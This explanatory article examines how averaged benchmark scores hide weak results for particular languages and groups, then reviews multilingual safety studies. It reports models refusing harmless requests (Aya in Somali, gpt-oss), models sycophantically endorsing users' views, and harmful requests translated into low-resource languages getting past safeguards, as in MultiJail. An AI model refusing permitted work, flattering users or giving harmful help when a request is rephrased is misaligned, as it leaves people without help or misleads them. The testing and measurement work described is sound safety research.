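# Safety and accuracy gaps that average language model scores hide

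## How an average score can hide a failing group

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text, such as answers to questions. General-purpose models like Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini take requests on nearly any subject and in dozens of languages. Early in training, developers fit the model to text, much of it from the web. In a later stage, called safety training, they teach it to decline or redirect harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon.

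Researchers test how well a model works by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The usual score on a knowledge test is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. Safety tests use the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful test requests the model helps with. They should also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would have an unsafe-response rate of zero but be useless.

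A short script can mark multiple-choice answers. Longer answers need a reader, and human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a judge model, which is a second language model instructed to grade the first one's answers. Judge models also make mistakes, and *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that their grades vary with the language of the answer.

Whoever does the grading, the public usually sees an aggregate score, which averages a model's results over many test items, languages or tasks. The alternative is to count results separately for each stratum (plural strata), a named part of the inputs or users, such as one language, one subject, or a combination like medical questions in Hindi. A stratum can also be a dialect, a regional or social group's variety of a language, with its own vocabulary and grammar.

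The groups that cause most concern are low-resource languages, those with little digital text to train on. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) found that researchers apply the term both to languages with few native speakers and to Quechua, which has millions. The number of speakers is also a poor guide to what technology exists for a language. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) counted as many language models for Breton, which has about 200,000 speakers, as for Igbo, which has about 31 million. Gaps between languages affect safety as well as knowledge. In *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined about 90% of harmful requests in English but 35–55% in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala.

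### The weights inside an average

Suppose the test items fall into K strata. Write s_k for the model's score in stratum k, and w_k for the weight of that stratum, where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The aggregate score is then

S = Σ w_k s_k = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_K s_K

If one group has a weight of 1% and its score falls by 40 points, the average falls by 0.4 points. A reader who sees only the average can't tell this apart from a 0.4-point drop in every group. Every average gives each group a weight, even if the people who compiled it never thought about the weights.

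The default is to divide the number of correct answers by the number of questions, which weights each stratum by its share of the test items. The weights then depend on what the compilers happened to collect. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined data from LMArena, a public site where visitors see answers from two models side by side and vote for the better one. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development, a share nobody had chosen, and one question about how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" appeared 205 times.

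An accident like that matters more when the model's performance is more uneven. If all the s_k are equal, the weights don't affect S. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) supports this with results from 19 benchmarks and five model families. Thinning out the overrepresented subdomains changed the aggregate score substantially where performance was uneven across subdomains, and less where it was even.

Another option is to weight every stratum equally, so that each of K languages counts for 1/K and a small language matters as much as English. But the result then depends on what counts as a separate language. Arabic gets one share if it counts as a single language, but three if Egyptian, Moroccan and Tunisian Arabic count separately.

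Weighting by share of use makes S the expected result for a request picked at random from real traffic. This is the natural choice for a company that wants to know how its typical customer fares. But people who get bad answers in their own language stop asking in it, so that language's share of use shrinks and the average rises even though the model is no better.

Estimates of potential demand avoid some of that circularity. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, used the number of speakers, and put speaker weights and equal weights on a single scale. If language l has n_l speakers, its weight is

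w_l = n_l^τ / Σ n_j^τ

where the sum runs over all languages j and τ is a number between 0 and 1. At τ = 1 a language with 100 million speakers counts a hundred times as much as one with a million. At τ = ½ it counts ten times as much, and at τ = 0 the two count the same.

Blasi and colleagues then asked which languages developers should improve first to raise the global average. When τ is near 1, the answer is Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish and other widely spoken languages that current technology already serves fairly well. The answer shifts to languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba at middle values of τ, and to small languages such as Warlpiri and North Sami as τ approaches 0. These answers differ only because τ changes, and no measurement can determine its right value.

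### A worked example: Claude Haiku 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) introduced Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 as one of the company's small, fast models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page in its developer documentation, listed the model's results in 14 languages besides English, next to those of larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each result is a percentage of the same model's score in English. The test was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects that professional translators had put into each language. The questions were therefore matched prompts, versions of one request that differ only in language, dialect or stated user, so harder questions can't explain a lower score in one language.

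| Language | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 96.4 | 98.2 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 96.1 | 97.8 |
| Italian | 96.0 | 97.9 |
| French | 95.7 | 97.5 |
| German | 94.3 | 97.0 |
| Indonesian | 94.2 | 97.3 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 94.2 | 96.9 |
| Japanese | 93.5 | 96.8 |
| Korean | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Arabic | 92.5 | 97.2 |
| Hindi | 92.4 | 96.7 |
| Bengali | 90.4 | 95.4 |
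| Swahili | 78.3 | 91.1 |
| Yoruba | 52.7 | 79.7 |
| **Average of the 14** | **90.0** | **95.4** |

Haiku 4.5 averages 90.0% of its English score across the fourteen languages. Weighting by item or by language gives the same average because every language has the same questions. Twelve languages are above this average and two, Swahili and Yoruba, are far below it, which a reader could not tell from the average alone. The model loses almost half of its English score in Yoruba, but including Yoruba lowers the average by less than three points, from 92.9% to 90.0%. The effect would be even smaller if languages were weighted by share of use. If Yoruba made up half a percent of requests, it would lower the average by about 0.2 points.

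The comparison with Sonnet 4.5 matters more to anyone choosing between the two models. The smaller model scores 5.4 points lower on average, but 27 points lower in Yoruba.

Scores relative to English are percentages of a model's English score, not of the questions asked. A model that answered 80% of the questions correctly in English and had a relative score of 52.7% in Yoruba would answer about 42% correctly in Yoruba. The test has four options per question, so blind guessing would get 25%.

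These results are for a 2025 model, and the gap has since narrowed considerably. By late November 2026, Anthropic's *Multilingual support* had a new table in which the small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, reached 87.0% of its English score in Yoruba and the strongest, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 98.5%. The new figures come from a different set of translated questions, Global-MMLU, so subtracting one table from the other would not reliably measure the improvement, but a change that large is very unlikely to be an artefact of translation. All four models in the new table still score lowest in Yoruba, and the smallest model still has the largest shortfall. Both tables cover the same fourteen languages, which do not include Hausa, Igbo or Quechua.

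### When the weights decide which model is better

Weights can do more than soften a bad result. They can change which of two models comes out ahead. Take two hypothetical models and two languages:

| | English | Yoruba | Average at 95/5 | Average at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 50% | 96.55% | 74.5% |
| Model B | 95% | 90% | 94.75% | 92.5% |

Model A scores 4 points higher than model B in English but 40 points lower in Yoruba. If English makes up 95% of the weight, model A's average is 1.8 points higher. With equal weights, model B's is 18 points higher. The averages tie when English has a weight of 10/11, or about 91%, so a buyer who gives English more weight than that and chooses by the average will buy model A.

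Changing the weights can reverse the order of two models only if each scores higher than the other in at least one stratum. The evidence suggests that such reversals happen among real models often enough to matter, mostly near the top of a ranking.

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, tested models on more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams, and weighted every language equally. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average and ranked first in 55 languages. Another model scored higher in each of the other 36, but only 8 of those differences were statistically significant, and the rankings within each language mostly resembled the global one. A user who chooses the model with the best average will therefore usually get a good model, but in a few languages another model is demonstrably better.

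Model rankings shift more when results are split by task. In the LMArena votes, Jung and colleagues found that minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found pairs of models with similar overall accuracy but quite different strengths across subjects and skills. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) used a benchmark in eight languages and found that 7 of 15 pairs of models swapped order from one language to another.

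### Gender Shades and the demand for results by group

The demand for separate results for each group predates today's chatbots and owes much to an audit of face-analysis software. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. They suspected that existing sets of test photographs were lopsided, so they assembled a new set showing 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each person for perceived gender and for skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology. The error rates, in percent, were as follows.

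| Product | All faces | Women | Darker skin | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 10.7 | 12.9 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 21.3 | 16.5 | 34.5 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 34.7 | 0.3 |

Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out that a company could use the overall figure to justify putting its product on the market. Breaking the results down by gender alone or skin type alone understates the problem, which is fully visible only when the two are combined. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but at least 61% of the errors for every product.

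The mix of people in older test sets would have hidden much of this. In IJB-A, a US government face benchmark, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. With that mix and the same error rates for each of the four groups, Microsoft's overall error would fall from 6.3% to about 2.2%, and IBM's from 12.1% to about 5.1%.

Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone to check whether lower-quality photographs from the African parliaments than from the European ones could explain the gap. South Africa's parliament had both lighter- and darker-skinned members, and its photographs were sharp and consistent. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

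They concluded that developers should report accuracy by subgroup. By 2026, Jung and colleagues described breaking results down as a common response to the limits of a single score, but they objected that someone other than the user chooses the groups and decides how much each one counts.

### Two ways to write a requirement

The same choice faces anyone who wants to set a minimum standard for a model, whether in a law, a purchasing contract or a developer's own rules for release. One form limits the average:

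*Failure rate at most ε on distribution D.*

Here ε is the highest failure rate that the author of the rule will tolerate, and D describes the requests that count and how often each kind occurs. "Failure" can mean a wrong answer, help with a harmful request, or anything else a test can detect. The other form is a stratified requirement, with a limit for each stratum:

*Failure rate at most ε_g for every stratum g in a list G.*

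Suppose the strata divide D without overlapping, and let f_g be the failure rate in stratum g and w_g its share of D. The limit on the average requires only that Σ w_g f_g ≤ ε. If the model never fails anywhere else, a single stratum can have a failure rate as high as ε/w_g. With ε at 1%, the model can still meet the requirement if it fails on half the requests from a group that sends 2% of the total, or on every request from a group that sends 1% or less.

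A stratified requirement rules this out for every group on the list. If the groups in G cover all of D and no group's limit ε_g is larger than the overall limit ε, it also guarantees the limit on the average, because an average can't exceed its largest value. When all the ε_g are equal, the requirement is equivalent to a limit on the worst-group score, which is the model's score in the group where it does worst.

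However, this protects only the groups on the list. Suppose a regulator in 2018 had allowed face-analysis software an error rate of up to 15% for each of four groups: women, men, people with darker skin and people with lighter skin. Microsoft's product would have passed, since its highest error rate for any of the four was 12.9%, even though it misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women.

An average score for one language can also hide differences among its speakers. Blasi and colleagues found question-answering systems about 10% less useful to speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to Swahili speakers in Kenya, so a single score for Swahili would average the two groups together. Romanou and colleagues measured how much more accurately models answer questions about local facts in Spanish than in English translation. The advantage was larger for Cuba and Bolivia than the average across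 Spanish-speaking countries, and smaller for Panama and Uruguay.

G cannot practically include every group, because there are more than 6,500 languages, and each combination of a language with a country, a subject or a type of user is another candidate. *INCLUDE-2.0* has 127 pairs of language and country and 29 domains of knowledge, which makes 3,683 possible strata. If its 220,000 questions were spread evenly, each stratum would have about 60. Somebody therefore has to choose the groups, and the rule does not specify who. A developer knows most about how people use its model, but has a strong incentive to name the groups it already serves well. A regulator has less of that incentive but also much less of the data. Proposals for choosing the groups range from using categories fixed in law to slice discovery, which searches test results for high-error strata that nobody had named beforehand.

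A limit on the average also depends on someone's choice, because whoever decides what goes into D also decides how much each group counts. But an outsider can read G and notice which groups are missing. The weights in D are usually implicit in a test set, so finding them requires counting the examples from each group.

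## Refusal tests that put the same request in many languages

Language is an obvious first way to divide a safety requirement into strata. Models are not always less safe in languages with less text, although researchers often say they are, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, describes the evidence for that claim as consistent. Some models give more unsafe answers in English than in any other language tested, and some of the largest reported gaps come from models whose answers in the low-resource language are nonsense that wouldn't help anyone do harm.

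### How a matched-prompt test works

Researchers start with a list of requests that a safe model should decline, usually in English and often taken from an existing benchmark. They translate each request into the other languages to make matched prompts. Native speakers usually translate better than software, but they are expensive, so researchers who want to cover dozens of languages will probably use machine translation.

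Researchers then send every version to the model. Models pick each word partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request once and help with it the next time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Some researchers set it to zero and ask once. This takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it doesn't show how close the model came to answering differently. Others ask many times and record the share of safe answers.

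The answers are then graded by people, by a judge model or by a program that searches for refusal phrases. Two labels, safe and unsafe, are usually enough in English. In a low-resource language, many answers are incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language, and the graders need a rule for counting them. Gibberish counts as a failure if the test measures refusals, but as a success if it measures harmful help.

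Finally, the researchers compare each language with English. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 of 100 requests in English and to 28 of the same 100 in Swahili, and that 8 requests get unsafe answers in both. The unsafe-response rate is then 18 percentage points higher in Swahili, or 2.8 times as high. The researchers can also drop the 10 requests that got unsafe answers in English, since the change of language can't have caused those. The model gives unsafe answers in Swahili to 20 of the other 90, or 22%.

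Conditioning the rate on English in this way can change which model looks safest. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten models in 79 languages and found that safety in English did not reliably carry over to low-resource languages. Nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone switched between three ways of conditioning the rate, even though the models' answers stayed the same.

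### MultiJail and XSafety

Concern about these gaps grew when *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reported that GPT-4's safeguards were much weaker in low-resource languages than in English. In the same month, Deng, Zhang and colleagues introduced MultiJail in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). Later researchers have reused this benchmark many times. It has 315 harmful requests, 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a collection Anthropic published. Native speakers translated them into nine languages.

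Deng and colleagues sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They called a language high-resource if it made up more than 1% of the archive (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese), medium-resource between 0.1% and 1% (Arabic, Korean, Thai), and low-resource below that (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese). They put each request to GPT-4 and to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, at temperature zero. They then used software to translate the answers into English and GPT-4 to grade them. The unsafe-response rates, in percent, were as follows.

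| Languages | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| High-resource | 4.34 | 3.60 |
| Medium-resource | 11.32 | 4.13 |
| Low-resource | 14.92 | 10.16 |

Both models were about three times as likely to give an unsafe answer in a low-resource language as in a high-resource one. However, Bengali's rate of 28.25% raised ChatGPT's low-resource average to 14.92%, so Swahili and Javanese must have averaged about 8.3%, which is below the medium-resource figure. GPT-4's pattern depends less on Bengali, without which its low-resource average would still be 8.9%.

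Wang and colleagues built a larger benchmark, XSafety, at about the same time. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly 28,000 prompts in ten languages and 14 categories of harm, translated with Google Translate. According to *PowerBench* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that four models produced unsafe content more often in every other language than in English. By the end of 2023, two benchmarks with different requests and different translators had given similar results, but the models they tested are now several generations old.

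### Somali, West African languages and a six-language probe

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tests whether models refuse harmful requests in Somali, which has 15–20 million native speakers. It pairs 100 harmful requests from two English test sets with Somali translations that Dahir, a native speaker, checked. Dahir ran four open models, which anyone can download. They have 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and are small enough to run on a personal computer. Each model answered every request once, at temperature zero, under an English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the answers as refusal, compliance or unclear, and Dahir graded by hand the 34 of 800 that it declined to classify.

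| Model | English: refused | English: complied | Somali: refused | Somali: complied | Somali: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Refusals fell by 40 points for Gemma and 93 for Llama, but these drops overstate the loss of safety because most of the missing refusals became unclear answers. The number of unsafe answers rose by 12 for Llama and 10 for Gemma, stayed the same for Qwen and fell by 13 for Aya. Dahir read the 30 Somali answers in the "complied" column and found that only nine were coherent passages of Somali, all from Gemma.

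Dahir then gave the models 50 harmless requests to find out whether they could use Somali. Gemma stayed on topic in 62% of its answers, Aya in 22%, Llama in 6% and Qwen in none. Aya also declined 34% of these harmless requests, so its low rate of unsafe answers is not evidence of good judgment. For three of the four models, the benchmark mainly measured how little Somali they know. Gemma knows some Somali, so its result is more informative, and it did become less safe.

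*LSR* found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused less often in West African languages than in English, but this result is harder to interpret. The benchmark has only 14 requests per language, so one changed answer moves a rate by seven percentage points. The English requests are blunt, while those in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala were written from scratch and put the same intent in local cultural settings, so the drop could come from the language, the wording or both. The grading program looks for English refusal phrases, so it would count a long refusal written in Hausa as compliance.

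*LSR* also makes an error in its summary measure, which it defines as the share of English refusals that disappear, 1 − R_L/R_EN, where R_L and R_EN are the refusal rates in language L and in English. For Igala that would be 1 − 0.35/0.90 = 0.61, but the published value is 0.55, which is 0.90 minus 0.35. The paper's result is a good reason to test these languages properly, but it is not a good estimate of how unsafe the model is in them.

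A test can avoid these faults and still need little time or computing power. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) tested the same Llama model as Dahir on a laptop in about two hours. The model received the same 75 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. One program did the translation and another labelled the answers. None of the 75 English answers was unsafe, compared with 35 of 375 (9.3%) in the other languages. The rates in those languages ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali, close to the 12% that Dahir found for this model in Somali.

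Gaikwad reports a probability of 0.0013 of seeing so large a difference by chance. That figure is too low, because the 375 prompts are five translations of the same 75 requests, not independent trials. But the gap doesn't depend on pooling the languages. Even in Tagalog, which had the fewest failures, the split of five failures to none would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Noise in the grading is a bigger worry, since no native speaker checked the labels.

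Gaikwad also left out 25 requests for copyrighted text. The model would recite English song lyrics but couldn't write Yoruba well enough to do the same, so including these requests would have made it seem more cautious in Yoruba than it was.

### Agreeing with the user

Safety training covers more than refusals. Developers also try to stop models from endorsing whatever the user seems to believe, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured it in 38 languages and on 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities. They knew that open models often write badly in low-resource languages, so they did not ask for any writing. They gave each model a prompt and two fixed replies, one that endorses the user's view and one that declines or disagrees, and calculated which reply the model found more likely.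 The score of a reply y to a prompt x is

S(x, y) = (1/N) Σ log P(t_i | x, t_1, …, t_{i−1})

where t_1 to t_N are the tokens of the reply (words or pieces of words) and P is the probability the model gives to each token after everything before it. Dividing by N stops long replies from losing merely because they are long. A model counts as sycophantic on an item if the endorsing reply scores higher. With 150 items per topic and language, the six models made 1,128,600 such choices.

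| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 languages nearly absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models were most sycophantic in the last group, which includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, whose developers paid special attention to some of the low-resource languages, did about as well in those as in the high-resource ones. Sarvam-M did much worse in the languages outside its specialty. This suggests that models don't have to be less safe in low-resource languages if developers train for them.

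Forced choice only partly separates a model's preferences from its command of the language, though Shah and colleagues argue that it separates the two. A model that understood neither reply and chose at random would endorse the user about half the time. The rates in the last column lie between 35% and 57%, so much of the rise could come from models losing the preference for disagreeing that they have in English, rather than gaining a preference for agreeing.

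The results by topic also fit that reading, because the gap between the first and last groups of languages was about as large for neutral topics as for safety-critical ones. For Qwen 2.5, for example, it was 18.2 points for neutral topics and 19.8 for safety-critical ones. Random choice can't explain everything, since several models endorsed the user more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. A bias towards replies with common words might explain those rates, but whatever the cause, the models no longer reliably challenge the user.

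### Separating the model, the request and the language

A raw unsafe-response rate doesn't distinguish between a model that is unsafe in general, a request that is hard to recognise as harmful, and a problem that occurs only in one language. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes using MultiJail's 315 requests in ten languages. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, which produced about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded each response on a scale, and the researchers then reduced the grades to safe or unsafe.

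Their method, item response theory, comes from school testing, where a student's chance of a correct answer depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the student is a model configuration, the question is a harmful request, and the correct answer is a safe one:

P(safe) = σ(α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

The symbols mean the following.

- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.
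- θ_j is how safe configuration j is in general.
- δ_jL is how much safer that configuration is in language L than its general level. A negative value means it is less safe there.
- β_i is how hard request i is to handle safely in English.
- γ_L is the difficulty that language L adds to every request, for every model.
- τ_iL is the further difficulty that request i has in language L and that the other terms can't account for.
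- α_i is how sharply request i separates safer configurations from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition.

In an invented example, a fairly safe model has θ = 2, and a request has β = 0.5 and α = 1.5. In English, the chance of a safe answer is σ(1.5 × (2 − 0.5)) = σ(2.25), or about 90%. In Swahili, with δ = −0.3, γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.8, the bracket becomes (2 − 0.3) − (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2, and the chance falls to σ(1.5 × 0.2) = σ(0.3), or about 57%. If τ were zero, it would be about 82%. Most of the drop therefore comes from τ, the added difficulty of this particular request in Swahili, and a developer could look for the reason by reading the translation.

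A second model might have θ = 0.3 and δ = 1.2 in Swahili. Its chance of a safe answer to the same request is 43% in English and 50% in Swahili, even though the request is harder in Swahili for both models.

The data alone can't determine all of these values, because raising every τ in Swahili by 0.1 and lowering γ by 0.1 would leave the predictions unchanged. To address this, Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages, held their τ close to zero, and pushed the other τ values towards zero unless the data supported values further away. The choice of those 40 is a weak point. In simulations resembling the real data, with half of all requests given a true gap, 27% of the chosen requests were wrong picks.

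Still, the fitted model predicts held-out responses well. Given one safe and one unsafe response, it gave the safe one a higher probability of being safe 94% of the time, compared with 89% when τ was removed. So the gaps for particular requests are not just noise.

These gaps were most common in Javanese and Swahili, as one would expect. Among the 275 requests outside the chosen 40, the share that was unusually hard for its language (τ larger than the size of γ) was 44% in Javanese, 34% in Swahili, and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Answers in low-resource languages also varied more from one run to the next, so a test that runs each request only once is least reliable in those languages, where testing matters most.

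### Models that fail most in English

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, though on the standard account it should have been the safest for nearly every model. The 22 were all 16 configurations from xAI's Grok family, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Anthropic's Claude. The 61 configurations cover only 16 models, so a fairer count is 6 of 16, about the same proportion.

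Only Grok's reversal was clearly large. Its configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. The versions that answer without first writing out their reasoning did so for 35.4% of requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali. DeepSeek's unsafe-response rate was only about 3% across all ten languages, so the differences between its languages are probably small. The GPT models often followed the standard pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

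English also had the highest unsafe-response rate when Zhang and colleagues averaged over all configurations. But Grok had by far the highest rates and supplied about a quarter of the configurations, so a different selection of models would have given a different answer. The average hides how much weight each model gets, which is the same problem as with averages over languages.

The reversal doesn't come from treating English as the reference language. Zhang and colleagues refitted their model with each of the other nine languages as the reference, and English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations. They also repeated the test with 3,080 prompts from XSafety and found the reversal in 22 of 53 configurations. They take this as evidence that the reversal isn't a quirk of MultiJail, which seems fair. However, eight Grok configurations showed it only with MultiJail and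 eight GPT configurations only with XSafety, so whether a particular model fails most in English evidently depends on the prompts.

Zhang and colleagues don't know the cause. They suggest that developers may have struck different balances between helpfulness and safety.

### Whether the gaps are real

Mistranslation is the most obvious rival explanation. If a translation garbles a request or removes its harmful meaning, the test no longer uses the same request in every language. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to rate 945 of MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The raters judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. Together these make up 11% of the sample, a high share for a benchmark that relied on human translators.

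Translation quality barely predicts whether a request will be unusually hard. The correlation between automatic quality scores and τ was about −0.10, so the scores explain about 1% of the variation in τ. Bad translations matter mainly in the most extreme cases. One request about theft accounts for seven of the fifteen largest gaps. Its Bengali translation lost the criminal meaning, so a model could give a harmless answer and still appear unsafe. This request must be part of the reason Zhang and colleagues found the largest gaps for theft and other physical crimes.

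The 1% is probably an underestimate. No native speaker rated the translations into Javanese and Swahili, the languages with the most gaps. The automatic scores agreed only weakly with native speakers' ratings where both existed, and a noisy measure of translation quality makes the effect of quality look smaller. But poor translation can't be the whole explanation. Every model received the same translations, yet Grok failed most in English while GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. In Gaikwad's probe, keeping only requests on which two translation programs roughly agreed changed each language's rate by at most 2.4 points.

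Failure to understand the request is a more serious problem, at least for small models. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) asked models to state the goal of a harmful request in English. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal 99.2% of the time when the request was in English, but only 10.0–48.4% of the time in four lower-resource languages. They also gave harmful answers less often in those languages (52.7%, against 64.3% in English), so a reader who saw only that figure would think they were safer there. The larger models identified 60.1–94.7% of the goals, and refusal remained their most common response in every language.

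Grok's better results outside English could in principle have the same cause. Zhang and colleagues had another model search Grok's answers for signs of incomprehension. It found them in 4% of the Javanese answers and in fewer than 2% of those in Swahili and Bengali. Removing those answers changed the unsafe-response rates by less than a point, and English stayed at least six points worse. But the instructions told that model to count every refusal as real understanding, so the check would miss cases where Grok recognised one alarming word and declined without following the rest.

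Models can also refuse more often in a language they understand poorly. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found that two small models refused long, adversarially worded requests 28 and 41 points more often in Bengali than in English. The answers they did give were also less harmful outside English, which suggests that the models couldn't follow the wording. A test that mixed such requests with plain ones could find almost any difference between languages, depending on the proportions.

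The choice of grader can change a result even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) used three automatic graders to score the same 150 cases in low-resource languages. A search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% as harmful compliance, a grader trained for the task counted 62.7%, and the third counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

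Results for Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba also conflict. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests, while Gaikwad found unsafe content in 7 of 75 answers, or 9.3%. The studies used different requests, but that can hardly explain a ninefold gap. The larger figure probably includes every answer that failed to refuse, while the smaller one includes only answers with harmful content. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that the same model never refused a Yoruba request and that low measured harm in Yoruba often reflected poor comprehension.

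Graders may also be less accurate in some languages than others. *AfriGuard* (2026) used a standard grader and found low refusal rates in most of the ten African languages it tested, but the grader's training had not focused on those languages, so it may have missed refusals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes an international exercise in which judge models' assessments differed from those of human experts in several languages.

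Zhang and colleagues checked their grading more carefully than most. Two of them graded 300 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether an answer was safe 93% and 97% of the time, though they read most of the answers through machine translation. The verdicts of three judge models differed only slightly more on the requests with the largest gaps, so grading error explains little of τ. Changing the judge moved the unsafe-response rate of the three configurations they tried by less than four percentage points. That is far too little to erase Grok's reversal, but enough to obscure the differences among models whose rates are only 3–6%.

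Cultural mismatch remains a possible explanation for the extreme gaps, but the evidence for it is weak. Even in perfect translation, a request that mentions an American institution or uses an American slur may come across differently to a speaker of Bengali or Thai than to an American. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme gaps and judged that 12 involved a foreign concept or a change in how threatening the request sounded. They did not label a comparison set of requests with ordinary gaps, so we can't tell whether 12 is unusually high. MultiJail's requests come from English sources, and perhaps 40% of all of them would seem culturally foreign.

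### Where low-resource languages are less safe

Not every model becomes less safe as the text available in a language shrinks. Grok is the clearest exception, and some models show hardly any gap in either direction. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* found that Gemini 2.0 Flash understood requests well and rarely gave harmful answers in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters had an unsafe-response rate of zero in languages as different as Albanian, Amharic and Bengali. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss also came close to zero, but it refused many harmless requests in every language.

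Small open models, with up to about ten billion parameters, lose most of their refusals in languages they handle very poorly, and mostly produce useless text instead. The user gets neither help nor a clear warning, but this is much less dangerous than the refusal counts imply. Models that handle the language better often do give more harmful help in it than in English. This happened with GPT-4 in 2023, with the smaller GPT models in many of Zhang and colleagues' tests, and with Gemma 2 in Somali. When researchers counted harmful answers instead of missing refusals, the increase was usually about ten percentage points or less.

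These increases could grow before they shrink. Gemma was the best of Dahir's four models at Somali and also the only one to write coherent harmful answers in it. A model that learns a language before it learns to refuse in it will become more useful to everyone, including people with bad intentions. *PowerBench* describes one suggested cause, which is that models register the meaning of a harmful request in some African languages without triggering the refusal they learned in English.

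These results don't settle how the strongest models of late 2026 behave, because Zhang and colleagues tested the smaller and cheaper models of 2025 and earlier, and most of the open models here are older or weaker still. A safer conclusion is that a testing requirement should include English, low-resource languages and languages in between. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model helped with 1.1% of harmful requests in Chinese and 2.8% in Amharic, but with 24.4% in Albanian and 26.8% in Belarusian.

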